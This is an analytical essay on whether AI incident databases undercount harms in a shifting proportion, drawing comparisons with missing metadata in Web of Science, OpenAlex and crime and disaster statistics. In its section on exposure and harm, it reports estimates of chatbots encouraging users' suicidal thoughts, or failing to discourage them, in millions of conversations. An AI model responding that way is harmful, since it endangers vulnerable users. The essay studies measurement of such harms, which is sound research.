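# Do AI Incident Databases Miss a Changing Share of Harms? A Comparison with Missing Metadata in Bibliographic Databases

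## The databases and the trends read from them

An AI incident database is a public catalogue of events in which an artificial intelligence system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. One entry may describe a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, another an innocent person whom police arrested after a facial recognition match, and another an apparently AI-altered video of a Slovenian surgeon recommending a parasite remedy he had never endorsed. The idea comes from aviation and computer security, where shared records of failures help people avoid repeating them. AI has no official equivalent. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found laws requiring AI companies to report incidents in only three jurisdictions (the European Union, California and New York), and none of those laws requires anyone to publish the reports.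 People who want to know whether AI is doing more harm than last year therefore turn to catalogues that volunteers and software assemble, mostly from the news.

Those catalogues miss many incidents, as the people who run them admit. The recorded count is the number of incidents a database shows for a given year, and the recorded share is that count divided by the number of incidents that really happened that year. A low share would distort a trend little if it stayed the same from year to year. If it changes, the count may rise only because recording has improved, or stay flat while harm increases. The recorded share is hard to measure directly because nobody has a full list of AI harms to check against. Databases of academic papers have gaps too, but researchers who study science itself can often work out how many papers drop out of a search or a statistic, and in which years, because they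 can look up the papers.

### The incident databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in 2020 and is a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a report, which here means a source document, usually a news article but sometimes a court filing, an academic paper or a social media post. The site's advice to contributors is to submit when in doubt. Human editors then decide whether the report describes a new incident, belongs with one already listed, or does not qualify. One incident can have many reports, and a later lawsuit over the same event does not count as a new incident.

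The database's two editors currently define an incident as any event that implicates an AI system in "alleged harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). The harm need only be alleged, because the editors do not rule on whether each accusation is true. To decide whether AI was implicated, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A bank employee stopping a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer counts, but a robot detecting its own abnormal movement and shutting itself down usually does not. The editors call a danger that has not led to an event an "issue" and keep it out of the incident list.

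The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM), which takes no public submissions. AIM gets its news from Event Registry, a platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events", according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then label each event as an incident, a hazard or neither.

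The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm. Its 2024 definition, which the blog beSpacific reproduces, covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not. In practice this category is broad. In the first two days of December 2026, the software classified as hazards a warning from Elon Musk that AI might end humanity and a talk in which the Greek prime minister cautioned students about deepfakes. It also classified as hazards AI-driven attacks on two Greek ministries, which defenders had stopped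 before they did any damage. AIID's editors probably wouldn't list the warning or the talk, but they might well enter the attacks as a near-harm incident.

The third catalogue, AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies"), has the widest remit. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, say it extends to job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing, which they think is too broad. They object to an entry about smog from gas turbines at a data centre belonging to the AI company xAI, on the grounds that no AI application produced the smog. They also doubt that a copyright lawsuit over the training of OpenAI's models fits the OECD's definition, although in December 2026 the OECD's own software labelled a very similar suit, by the Dutch data company Icecat, an incident.

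The databases differ so much in what they include that their totals shouldn't be expected to match. In the table below, the September 2024 figures come from Agarwal and Nene, the spring 2026 figures from Mengesha and colleagues, and the most recent figures from the websites of the AI Incident Database and the OECD.

| Database | September 2024 | Spring 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | 759 incidents | 1,460 incidents | Numbering had reached 1828 (16 November) |
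| AIM | no figure | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | About 19,565 incidents and hazards together (3 December) |
| AIAAIC | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues | no figure | no figure |

The AIID number for November is an identifier, and editors retire identifiers when they merge duplicate records, so the true total is probably a little lower.

### Bibliographic databases and metadata

Bibliographic databases list academic papers as these catalogues list incidents, but on a vastly larger scale. Web of Science, owned by Clarivate, and Scopus, owned by the publisher Elsevier, are subscription products that select the journals they cover. Universities and governments use both to count publications and citations. Crossref is a non-profit association through which publishers register permanent identifiers for their papers, and it passes on whatever descriptions the publishers choose to deposit. OpenAlex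 is a free catalogue that draws on Crossref and many other sources and tries to include nearly everything.

The descriptive parts of a record are its metadata, and each part is a field. A paper's fields include its title, year, document type, abstract, author addresses and reference list. An AIID incident has a date, a description, a developer, a deployer (whoever put the system to use), the parties harmed and the systems involved. A record with an empty field is left out of any count that relies on that field. For example, a Brazilian paper without an author address will not appear in a search for papers from Brazil. Incident databases also have missing metadata. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, an article for *TIME*, reported that more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. A ranking of AI companies by number of incidents would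 omit these incidents.

Unlike an empty field, which can be counted, a missing record leaves no trace in the database that the event took place. AI incidents can go unrecorded in many ways.

### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into an incident database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

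Suppose a city welfare office buys a program that scores housing-benefit claims for likely fraud. The program wrongly flags a nurse whose hours change from week to week. The office stops her payments, and she falls two months behind on her rent.

Detection comes first, and it is easy here because her payments stop. If the program had cut her benefit by only a few euros a month, she might never have noticed. Attribution is harder because the letter she receives mentions only a "review". She blames a careless clerk until a caseworker lets slip that a computer score triggered it. Until then, nobody has connected the harm with AI.

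Next, somebody has to make a record, and the record has to survive. The caseworker opens a complaint file. If the office deletes such files after a year and nobody requests this one in time, the record is lost. Somebody with a reason to disclose the file must then do so, and the office has no such reason. In this case, a legal-aid lawyer with three similar clients obtains the file and takes it to a local newspaper reporter, who writes a story.

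The story still has to reach a database. For AIID, someone must read it and submit it. For AIM, Event Registry must follow that newspaper, and the software must then classify the article as news of harm from AI. Coverage of the newspaper is far from certain, since the OECD describes its sources as reputable international news outlets. Finally, the story must fall within the database's scope. If the program is a statistical model trained on old cases, the nurse's story should pass AIID's test, because without the score she would have kept her benefit. If it is a fixed list of rules in a spreadsheet, the editors may decide that no AI was involved. AIAAIC, which covers algorithms and automation generally, could easily accept the same story.

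Losses compound across the six filters. If four out of five harms got through each one, only about a quarter would reach the database (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). The people who run a database control only capture and scope. The other filters depend on victims, employers, lawyers and newsrooms, all of whom can change their habits even if the harms stay the same.

### What people read from the counts

People have read trends from the totals anyway. Booth reported that AIID incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. He also broke the rise down by type of harm, using a tool from Simon Mylius of the research group MIT FutureTech and his colleagues. The tool uses a language model to classify each incident by type and severity from news reports, though the researchers had not yet fully validated it. By its classifications, incidents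 in which people use AI maliciously, especially for scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022. Incidents arising from people's interactions with chatbots had also increased, including delusions that users developed in long conversations. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. Since 2023, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

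Daniel Atherton, AIID's lead editor, told Booth that part of the increase reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. Mengesha and colleagues argue more generally that a raw count mixes at least three things: how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely they use AI (the exposure), and how often a given amount of use ends in harm.

The most widely circulated figures are probably those in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It gives 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, and notes that the yearly figure stayed below 100 until 2022. One of its chapter highlights states that documented incidents "continued to rise". It also reports that AIM's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026 and that its six-month average was 326, so AIM logged nearly as many incidents in a typical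 month as AIID had for all of 2025. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) republishes the AIID series for a wider public. It notes that the series probably undercounts incidents, especially where there is less media coverage, and that the figures for past years can still change.

AIID has since added incidents faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new identifiers from May to July 2026, ending at 1618. By mid-November the numbering had reached 1828, for a total of about 358 additions in six and a half months, almost as many as the AI Index figure for all of 2025. The comparison is loose, because identifiers are assigned when editors add incidents, which may be well after they happened.

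The OECD reads its own monitor differently. In a note on the AIM site, it says that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's contents into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and finds that coverage of some has grown relative to the rest, coverage of others has shrunk, and some themes come and go. A chart of AIM data can therefore rise or fall depending on whether it shows incidents or incidents per AI story, and neither measure adjusts for the amount of AI in use.

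The boldest claim is a January 2026 forecast, based on AIID data, that the number of recorded incidents per year would be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030. Applied to the AI Index's 362 incidents for 2025, that would mean roughly 2,200 to 4,000 a year. The forecasters used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of events, and assumed that the expected total is multiplied by a constant factor each year. They allowed that factor to change around 2021, when the recorded numbers began to rise sharply, gave recent years extra weight, and scaled up the incomplete figures for 2025 using the usual monthly pattern of reports. They also tested the method on 2022 to 2024, withholding the actual results from the model. It did much better than a simple extension of the recent average for 2024, when incidents surged, but did not beat it in every year.

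The forecast range amounts to growth of about 43% to 62% a year for five years, which is close to the pace Booth reported for 2022 to 2024. The forecast assumes that this pace will hold and not level off as AI use matures. It also places misinformation among the three fastest-growing kinds of incident, although Booth found that reports of misinformation fell in 2025. The forecasters hoped that regulators and standards bodies would use the numbers to plan how much oversight capacity they need. They also stated that they had forecast recorded incidents, and that AIID's data alone cannot separate growth in harm from growth in reporting.

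## When an undercount distorts a trend

A database that captures one harm in ten can still give the right trend, so long as it captured one in ten the year before. Let H stand for the number of harms that really occurred in a year, c for the recorded share and R for the recorded count. Then

R = H × c

and the growth from one year to the next is

R₂ / R₁ = (H₂ / H₁) × (c₂ / c₁).

If the share is the same in both years, the last factor equals 1 and the count grows at the same rate as the harms. If the share changes, it changes the count proportionally, and readers can't distinguish that effect from a change in harms by looking at the count alone.

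Suppose true harms rise from 1,000 to 1,500. If a database records a steady 10% of them, its count rises from 100 to 150, correctly showing 50% growth. If the recorded share falls from 10% to 5%, the count drops from 100 to 75, and readers will conclude that harm fell by a quarter. If the share doubles to 20%, the count triples to 300. The count moves in the wrong direction whenever the share shrinks by a larger factor than harms grow. Here, that happens when the share falls below about 6.7%, two-thirds of its starting value.

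Epidemiologists face the same problem because clinics never test everyone who is ill. *Reporting errors in infectious disease outbreaks* examines how this affects estimates of the reproductive number, the average number of people one infected person infects. The estimate was unaffected when health services reported a constant fraction of cases, but it was too high when that fraction rose and too low when it fell. *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19* found the same result in simulations and identifies a gradual drift in the percentage of positive tests as a possible warning sign. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably the OECD's observation that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. But that share also falls when newspapers print more stories about AI investment, so it is a poor measure of how thoroughly people look for harm.

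Even when a database records a constant share of harms, its counts vary by chance. A database that records 1% of 1,000 harms will hold about ten, but chance could easily make that seven or thirteen. Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020) warn in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* that the usual confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty from seeing only some of the cases.

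### A measured example, and how far the error can go

Police in England and Wales count the crimes they record, and a separate household survey asks people which crimes they have experienced. Between the years ending March 2015 and March 2019, the police figures rose while the survey figures generally kept falling. *Exploring diverging trends* (2024), from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), attributes the divergence mainly to better police recording. Inspectors estimated that the police recorded 67% of the violent offences that came to their attention in 2014 and 90% in 2021. That improvement alone would raise the police count of violent offences by 34%. When the ONS removed violence from both series, the trends looked much more alike.

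The error was smaller for crime as a whole. The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR, 2024) puts the recording rate for all crimes except fraud at 80.5% in 2014 and 92.4% in 2021–22, an increase large enough to raise the count by about 15%. The rate had probably fallen before then. From 2004 to 2013, the police count shrank relative to the survey estimate, which ONS takes as a sign that forces were gradually following the counting rules less closely.

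The factor whose effect people want to measure can also change how much gets recorded. *Crime Reporting and Police* points out that a larger police force may write up more of the complaints it receives, so recorded crime can rise even while fewer people become victims. A newspaper that hires two AI correspondents could have a similar effect on an incident database.

A changing share can distort a trend more if it starts low. A police force that already records 67% of the violence reported to it can inflate its count by half at most, even if it starts recording all of it, while a share of 1% could grow a hundredfold. If AI databases captured 1% of harms, a rise to 1.5% within a year would by itself produce the 50% annual growth in AIID incidents that Booth reported, and the share could keep growing at that pace for eleven years before reaching 100%. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation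 AI Systems* (2026) makes this point in terms of bounds, stating that a larger unreported fraction widens the range of true gradients in harm that fit the recorded one.

*Challenges in control of COVID-19* argued that, unless community testing was expanding, poor reporting was more likely to hide the epidemic's growth than to exaggerate it consistently. Media attention, which plays a similar role for AI incidents, seems to have expanded, so this argument can't be relied on for AI incident counts.

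### More harm or more use

True harms are themselves the product of exposure, E, and the harm per unit of exposure, h. Since H = E × h, the recorded count is

R = E × h × c.

The distinction between E and h matters to regulators because they would respond differently to a chatbot that had become more dangerous than to one that had become more popular.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the amount of use from the danger per conversation when Americans seek a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged the user's thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, the number of conversations with bad responses rose by two-thirds, while their share of the total fell from 60%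 to 33%. The researchers relied heavily on OpenAI's data, assumed that users and chatbots elsewhere behave like those on ChatGPT, and rated their confidence as medium. When they simulated the uncertainty, 59% of the runs showed rising use with falling harm per conversation, and 32% gave no clear answer.

They also searched the incident databases for the same harm. In AIID they found two matching incidents for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Only six of the twelve concerned individuals who had come to harm or had suicidal thoughts. The others were safety tests or general accounts of a problem. Recorded individual cases therefore tripled, from two to six, while estimated harm grew 1.7 times, so the recorded share would have risen by a factor of 1.8. This is only an illustration, because the estimate counts conversations, while the database mostly holds tragedies. One more case in 2024 would have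 lowered the factor to 1.2.

Duplicates can also distort a count, as they did in AIM. The researchers found 8 matches there for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, so the number of distinct cases tripled. Because c is the count divided by the number of harms, repeated entries raise it just as better coverage does.

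Exposure to AI and the recording of incidents are hard to separate because they tend to grow together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares AI usage with incidents for insurers, warns that public attention to AI increases incident reports, creating a spurious link between usage and incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to correct for this by adding estimates of use, an adjustment for late reports, and Google search data as a measure of attention. But search data measure public curiosity, and editors may decide which stories to cover for other reasons.

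### When the mix of harms changes

The overall share of harms that a database records can fall even if it records each type of harm as well as before. Suppose there are two types. Reporters rarely miss type A, such as a fatal crash involving a self-driving car, and the database records 40% of cases. Type B is less noticeable, and the database records 1%. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model, in a country where people don't speak English, that marks down everyone in certain postcodes. If type A halves and type B triples, the overall share falls because type B makes up more of the total.

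| | Harms, year 1 | Recorded, year 1 | Harms, year 2 | Recorded, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A (40% recorded) | 100 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Type B (1% recorded) | 1,000 | 10 | 3,000 | 30 |
| Total | 1,100 | 50 | 3,050 | 50 |

The count stays at 50 while harms nearly triple. Neither type's recorded share has changed, but the overall share drops from 4.5% to 1.6% because most harms are now of the type the database rarely records.

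Demographers have a standard way of splitting such a drop into its causes. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published it in 1955 to compare death rates between populations with different age structures, and Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out the formula. For the recorded share it becomes

Δc = Σ c̄ₖ Δsₖ + Σ s̄ₖ Δcₖ

where sₖ is the fraction of all harms that belong to type k, cₖ is the recorded share of that type, Δ means the change between the two years and a bar means the average of the two. The first sum is the effect of a changing mix and the second is the effect of changes in recording. In the table the second sum is zero, so the mix explains the whole drop of 2.9 percentage points.

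If the database also improved its coverage of type B from 1% to 2%, the count would rise to 80 and the overall share would be 2.6%. The changing mix would lower the share by 2.9 percentage points, and the better coverage would raise it by 0.9. Readers would see recorded incidents rise by 60% in a year when harms rose by 177%.

Counting each type separately solves the problem in the table, since the recorded figures correctly show type A halving and type B tripling. This works only if the recorded share is steady within each type, which depends on how narrowly the types are defined. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. If deepfake scams spread from English into languages that the databases cover poorly, the recorded share of these scams will fall, and counting them separately will not reveal that change.

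### Missing fields and missing records

Empty fields can distort a trend, just as missing records can. The Emergency Events Database (EM-DAT), a catalogue of disasters kept at a Belgian university, has both problems, and EM-DAT's *General Issues* lists them separately. EM-DAT's keepers advise comparing it with a local or specialised catalogue to find missing events. Empty fields are visible in EM-DAT itself.

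In *Human and economic impacts of natural disasters*, Jones, Guha-Sapir and Tubeuf (2022) counted how often data were missing for natural disasters between 1990 and 2020. Total deaths were missing for 1.3% of events, total damage for 41.5%, and reconstruction costs for 96.2%. A chart of costs would therefore leave out many of the disasters that a chart of deaths from the same list would include.

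Missing records and missing fields can change in different directions. EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* attributes the steep rise in recorded disasters since the 1960s mainly to better technology and efforts to compile the data, and strongly recommends excluding data from before 2000 from trend analyses. Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?* also attributes the increase partly to reporting bias. EM-DAT therefore became better at listing disasters, yet Jones and colleagues found that several fields were more likely to be empty for disasters after 2002 than for earlier ones. They also treated the list of qualifying disasters as complete, which is an easy mistake to make because missing records leave no blank rows. EM-DAT's maintainers say the list is incomplete and that events near the threshold for entry are the most likely to be missing.

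A paper from the US Census Bureau distinguishes "item nonresponse", where a household skips a question, from "unit nonresponse", where a chosen household supplies no data. Even then, the surveyors know the household exists because it was on their list. Poland's statistics office, GUS, in *Terms used in official statistics*, describes a worse problem called coverage error, where the list itself lacks part of the population. An unreported AI harm is closer to coverage error because no full list of AI harms exists.

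### Missing at random

Whether missing data distort an analysis depends on why they are missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the data to go missing. Statisticians now teach his theory as three classes of missing data. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, point out that the 1976 paper never mentions one of them, "missing completely at random", and that later writers have used "missing at random" inconsistently.

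*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains the three classes of missing data with a weighing scale. If the battery dies, the lost weights are missing completely at random, because the failure is unrelated to what was on the scale. If the scale fails more often on a soft surface, and someone recorded the surface each time, the weights are missing at random. The term is unfortunate because the gaps do follow a pattern, but that pattern depends only on recorded data. If a worn scale fails more often under heavy objects, the weights are missing not at random. The remaining readings are then too light on average, and this bias can't be detected from the readings alone.

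If editors occasionally skip the developer field in an AI incident record by accident, the values are missing completely at random, and a ranking of developers loses only precision. If the chance that the field is blank depends only on the year, an analyst can correct for that because every record has a date. But if the companies with the most to lose work hardest to keep their names out of the news, the field is blank because of what it would have shown, and the ranking will make those companies look better than they should.

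Jones and colleagues tested whether the year, the type of disaster and the country's income predicted gaps in a disaster's record. These factors did, so the data are unlikely to be missing completely at random. No such test can rule out that the data are missing not at random, because that would require knowing the missing values. The researchers recommend repeating an analysis under different assumptions to see how much the result changes.

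Rubin's classes of missing data suit missing fields better than missing records. A record with an empty field still has other information, such as a date and a type, that can be used to adjust for the gap, whereas an unrecorded harm has none. Even if harms are missing completely at random within each year, which is the mildest case, the database can give the wrong trend. If every harm had a 2% chance of being recorded in 2024 and a 3% chance in 2025, regardless of type, each year's entries would be a fair sample of that year's harms. The database would show roughly what fraction of harms involved deepfakes, but it would overstate the ratio of 2025 harms to 2024 harms by about half. Estimating the total number of harms also requires knowing what share was recorded each year.

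### The argument in five premises

The argument that AI incident counts misstate the trend, and that bibliographic databases offer a useful comparison, depends on five claims, any of which could be wrong.

1. AI incident databases record only part of the harms. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that they hold only what someone has publicly reported or voluntarily submitted, which makes this the safest of the five. To refute it, one would need complete outside counts of several kinds of harm, kept by regulators or courts for instance, and would have to find nearly every case in the databases.

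2. The recorded share differs by type of harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, argues that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone could report. This claim would fail if outside counts of very different harms, sudden and slow, public and private, all gave about the same recorded share.

3. The recorded share changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes two opposing pressures: attention to AI brings in more reports, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. It suspects that growing underreporting heavily dominates. If the two pressures happened to cancel out, the share would hold steady, and Mengesha and colleagues count on stable biases when they compare one period with the next. A constant ratio between the databases and good outside counts over several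 years would refute the claim, provided the mix of harms had stayed much the same.

4. The change is large enough to alter the trend. The AI Index gives a 55% rise in AIID incidents from 2024 to 2025. If harms had actually been flat, the recorded share must have grown by 55%. If harms had doubled, it must have fallen by about 22%. Neither is hard to imagine when the share may be tiny, but imagining it is not evidence. Proof that the share moves by only a few percent a year would leave the reported rise largely intact, even if the databases missed most harms.

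5. Bibliographic databases show the same pattern for similar reasons. The first half of this claim is the easier one to check, because anyone can take a sample of papers and see which records lack an abstract or a reference list. It would be false if those gaps were spread evenly across years and document types. The second half could fail even if the first held. A publisher that neglects to supply an abstract usually has nothing to hide, whereas a company whose system has hurt someone may have a great deal. If concealment accounts for most unrecorded AI incidents, then the history of bibliographic databases is a poor guide to them, and the argument has to rely on evidence about AI alone.

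## How missing metadata hides publications

Missing abstracts can make a field seem to grow suddenly. Fosso Wamba and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Preparing for a Good AI Society?*, searched Web of Science for "artificial intelligence" and found that the number of publications at least doubled in 1991. Liu (2021), in *Caveats for the use of Web of Science Core Collection*, argues that much of this increase was an artifact of the database. Web of Science held many older papers but hardly any of their abstracts, so the search covered little more than their titles.

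### How a search doubled AI research

Fosso Wamba's team used a topic search, which finds a paper if the phrase occurs in its title, abstract, author keywords or "KeyWords Plus". Web of Science generates the KeyWords Plus terms from the titles of the works a paper cites.

Liu checked how often these fields were empty by searching for abstracts containing a word that began with any letter or digit, which returns practically every record with an abstract. The Science Citation Index Expanded, the part of Web of Science that covers the sciences, has about 9.15 million records from 1975 to 1989, and only about 8,000 of them had an abstract. The share of records with an abstract was 0.5% for 1989, 7.7% for 1990 and 66.0% for 1991, then rose slowly to 77.3% for 2019. Liu's main explanation is that Web of Science did not systematically collect abstracts from publishers before 1990.

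Suppose scientists published 900 AI papers every year, 300 with the phrase in the title and 600 with it only in the abstract. Suppose also that the database had abstracts for AI papers as often as for other records. The search would then find all 300 title matches every year, plus 0.5% of the other 600 in 1989, 7.7% in 1990 and 66.0% in 1991. The totals would be 303, 346 and 696, so the count would double in 1991 even though the number of papers published stayed the same.

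In general, the search finds

T + mA

papers, where T is the number with the phrase in the title, A the number with it only in the abstract, and m the share of records that have an abstract. With these values of m, the count doubles between 1990 and 1991 if A is about twice T. A topic that authors nearly always name in their titles would barely jump, and one they never name there would jump more than eightfold.

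Liu says only that the empty fields explain the 1991 jump "to a large extent". The study measured how often the fields were empty but did not recount AI papers by title alone, so it can't show how much of the jump was real growth.

The best reason to think that the database caused most of the increase is that papers on other subjects increased too. In *Perils of Keyword-Based Bibliometrics*, Geiger describes looking for the effect of a feature added in 1990 to a program for simulating molecules. Papers on enzymes that cited the program rose sharply afterwards, but so did all papers on enzymes, by 300% in a year. Geiger then tried topics from many disciplines. The number of papers on each was steady until 1990, rose by between 140% and 330% in a single year, and changed by no more than 10% in the year after. Real booms in so many fields are unlikely to start and stop together. Yet some historians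 and sociologists of science had attributed such surges, in subjects from oceanography to mental health, to events of the late 1980s.

Geiger attributes the jump to KeyWords Plus, which Web of Science introduced in 1990, while Liu gives more weight to abstracts. In Liu's data, the share of science articles and reviews with an abstract rose from 9.7% in 1990 to 82.1% in 1991, and the share with KeyWords Plus rose from 7.0% to 66.8%. Both could have contributed, but because they became common in the same year, the timing of the jump doesn't show how much each did.

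In other subjects the same gap closed more slowly. The share of social science articles and reviews with an abstract was 2.4% in 1990, 29.1% in 1991 and 65.4% in 1992. In the arts and humanities it was 2.3% in 1991, only 5.6% in 1998, and 73.6% in 2019. A topic search there could show twenty years of steady growth that comes partly from the increase in records with abstracts. This error would be easy to miss because a healthy field is also expected to grow gradually.

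### Papers without an address

Abstracts affect what a search finds, and author addresses affect which country or university gets credit for a paper. In *Missing author address information in Web of Science*, Liu, Hu and Tang (2018) examined more than 55 million records from 1900 to 2015 and found that over a fifth had no author address.

In the science index, about 75% of records from 1900 to 1944 lacked an address, as did about 98% of those from 1945 to 1972. Web of Science began to index addresses systematically for records from 1973, and from then until 2015 an average of 7.6% lacked one. A count of a country's science papers by address would therefore include about 2% of those from 1945 to 1972 and 92% of those from 1973 to 2015. Even if the country published at a constant rate, its output would appear to grow about 46-fold.

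The gaps also depend on the type of document. For 2006 to 2015, the address was missing from 0.8% of science articles and 0.4% of reviews, but from 12.4% of letters, 26.2% of editorials and 90.6% of news items. This is less alarming than it looks, since a news item often has no author address to record, and most evaluations of research leave news items out anyway. But articles and reviews have gaps of their own, which vary by language and field:

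| Articles and reviews with no address, 2006–2015 | Sciences | Social sciences | Arts and humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.7% | 2.3% | 16.5% |
| German | 7.0% | 9.1% | 51.7% |
| French | 4.2% | 10.6% | 46.7% |
| Russian | 5.4% | 33.1% | 67.6% |
| All languages | 0.8% | 2.7% | 23.3% |

These differences can create a trend even if indexing never changes. A humanities paper in Russian had about a 32% chance of showing an address, and one in English about 84%. If Russian scholars switched to English and those rates held, their country's visible output would rise by a factor of 2.6 even if they published no more papers. The rise would come from a change in the mix of languages, as with the mix of two types of harm in the previous section.

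A field can be empty because the publication itself never included the information. Liu and colleagues drew a random 2% sample (320) of the 15,959 articles and reviews from 2015 that had no address in Web of Science, and obtained the full text of 176. Of these, 105 gave no author address. The other 71, or 40%, had some address information, and 15 of those had a complete address. Many of the publications where addresses were missing most often were magazines such as *New Scientist* and *Forbes*, whose pieces Web of Science classes as articles. Half of all Dutch-language science papers lacked an address, and nearly all of those came from one veterinary trade magazine.

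Even prestigious publications lacked addresses, including more than 47,000 articles from *Nature* and 52 of the 199 publications with over 10,000 citations.

A field can also be partly empty. American authors' addresses often ended with the state, not the country. In the science index, 34% of American articles and reviews from 1997 had no "USA" in the address, compared with 0.1% from 1998. A search for "USA" in the address field would make American science appear to grow by about 51% in one year.

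### OpenAlex has more papers and emptier records

Web of Science has filled many of these gaps for recent papers, but OpenAlex has much larger ones. In *Frontlines and faultlines*, a study of how war has affected Russian and Ukrainian science, Ding (2026) counted the works in OpenAlex that had no country for any author.

| Year | All works | Share with no country | Works with a country |
|---|---|---|---|
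| 2000 | 3.53 million | 64.1% | 1.27 million |
| 2016 | 10.20 million | 61.2% | 3.96 million |
| 2020 | 11.07 million | 49.8% | 5.56 million |
| 2022 | 9.48 million | 35.5% | 6.12 million |
| 2023 | 9.92 million | 42.0% | 5.75 million |

Between 2016 and 2022, the number of works fell by 7%, while the number with a recorded country rose by 55%. In 2023, the number of works rose by 4.7%, but the number with a recorded country fell by 5.9%. An analyst who added up national totals would get the direction of change in the number of works wrong in both periods.

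Ding argues that trends in the data are still informative if metadata collection did not collapse during the shocks under study, in 2014 and 2022. It did not collapse in 2022, but the missing share fell by almost seven points that year and rose again the next, which is a concern so close to the shock. Ding also reports that only about 4.8% of author affiliations are missing from the Russian and Ukrainian papers. That is reassuring about the papers in the sample, but the sample includes only papers that OpenAlex had already assigned to Russia or Ukraine, so we can't tell from this figure how many Russian and Ukrainian papers have no country listed.

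OpenAlex's supply of data clearly changed around 2022. Microsoft Academic Graph, the catalogue from which OpenAlex inherited many of its records, had just closed. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) finds that the number of articles with no known journal or other source also fell sharply in 2022, and suggests the closure as a possible cause.

Reference lists can be missing too, even for well-cited papers. In *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, Fang and Evans (2025) studied OpenAlex papers that had gathered at least five citations within five years, and about 10% had no recorded references. Such gaps affect measures of how disruptive science is. Fang and Evans also found that, from about 1990, other researchers increasingly cited papers as self-contained tools or findings, a change that the internet might have encouraged.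 But when they included papers with no recorded references, the turning point moved to about 2010, which they acknowledge weakens the connection with the internet.

Borrego and Urbano (2025) examined the whole OpenAlex database in November 2025. Of its 271 million works, 40% had no abstract and 64% had no references. Some of those works were published without them. OpenAlex also does not reliably distinguish document types: of 1,751 records with "new editor in chief" in the title, it classed 74% as articles and only 20% as editorials. A high rate of missing references among "articles" may therefore partly reflect announcements that cite nothing.

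Broader coverage can come with less complete records, as it does for African research. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck, 2024) compared publications in African journals from 1996 to 2022. OpenAlex had about 1.06 million of them, Scopus 393,000 and Web of Science 358,000. But only 61% of the OpenAlex records had an author affiliation, compared with 95% in each of the other two, and only 45% had references, compared with 89% in Scopus and 95% in Web of Science.

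Records found only in OpenAlex were the least complete. Among publications with a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register, OpenAlex had references for 85% of those also in Scopus or Web of Science, but for 31% of those in OpenAlex alone. OpenAlex includes journals that the subscription databases leave out, so it has records that they lack, but those records often have missing fields. This is still an improvement, since OpenAlex has affiliations for 639,000 African publications, compared with 374,000 in Scopus. But as a database like this expands, its average completeness can fall even if no existing record gets worse.

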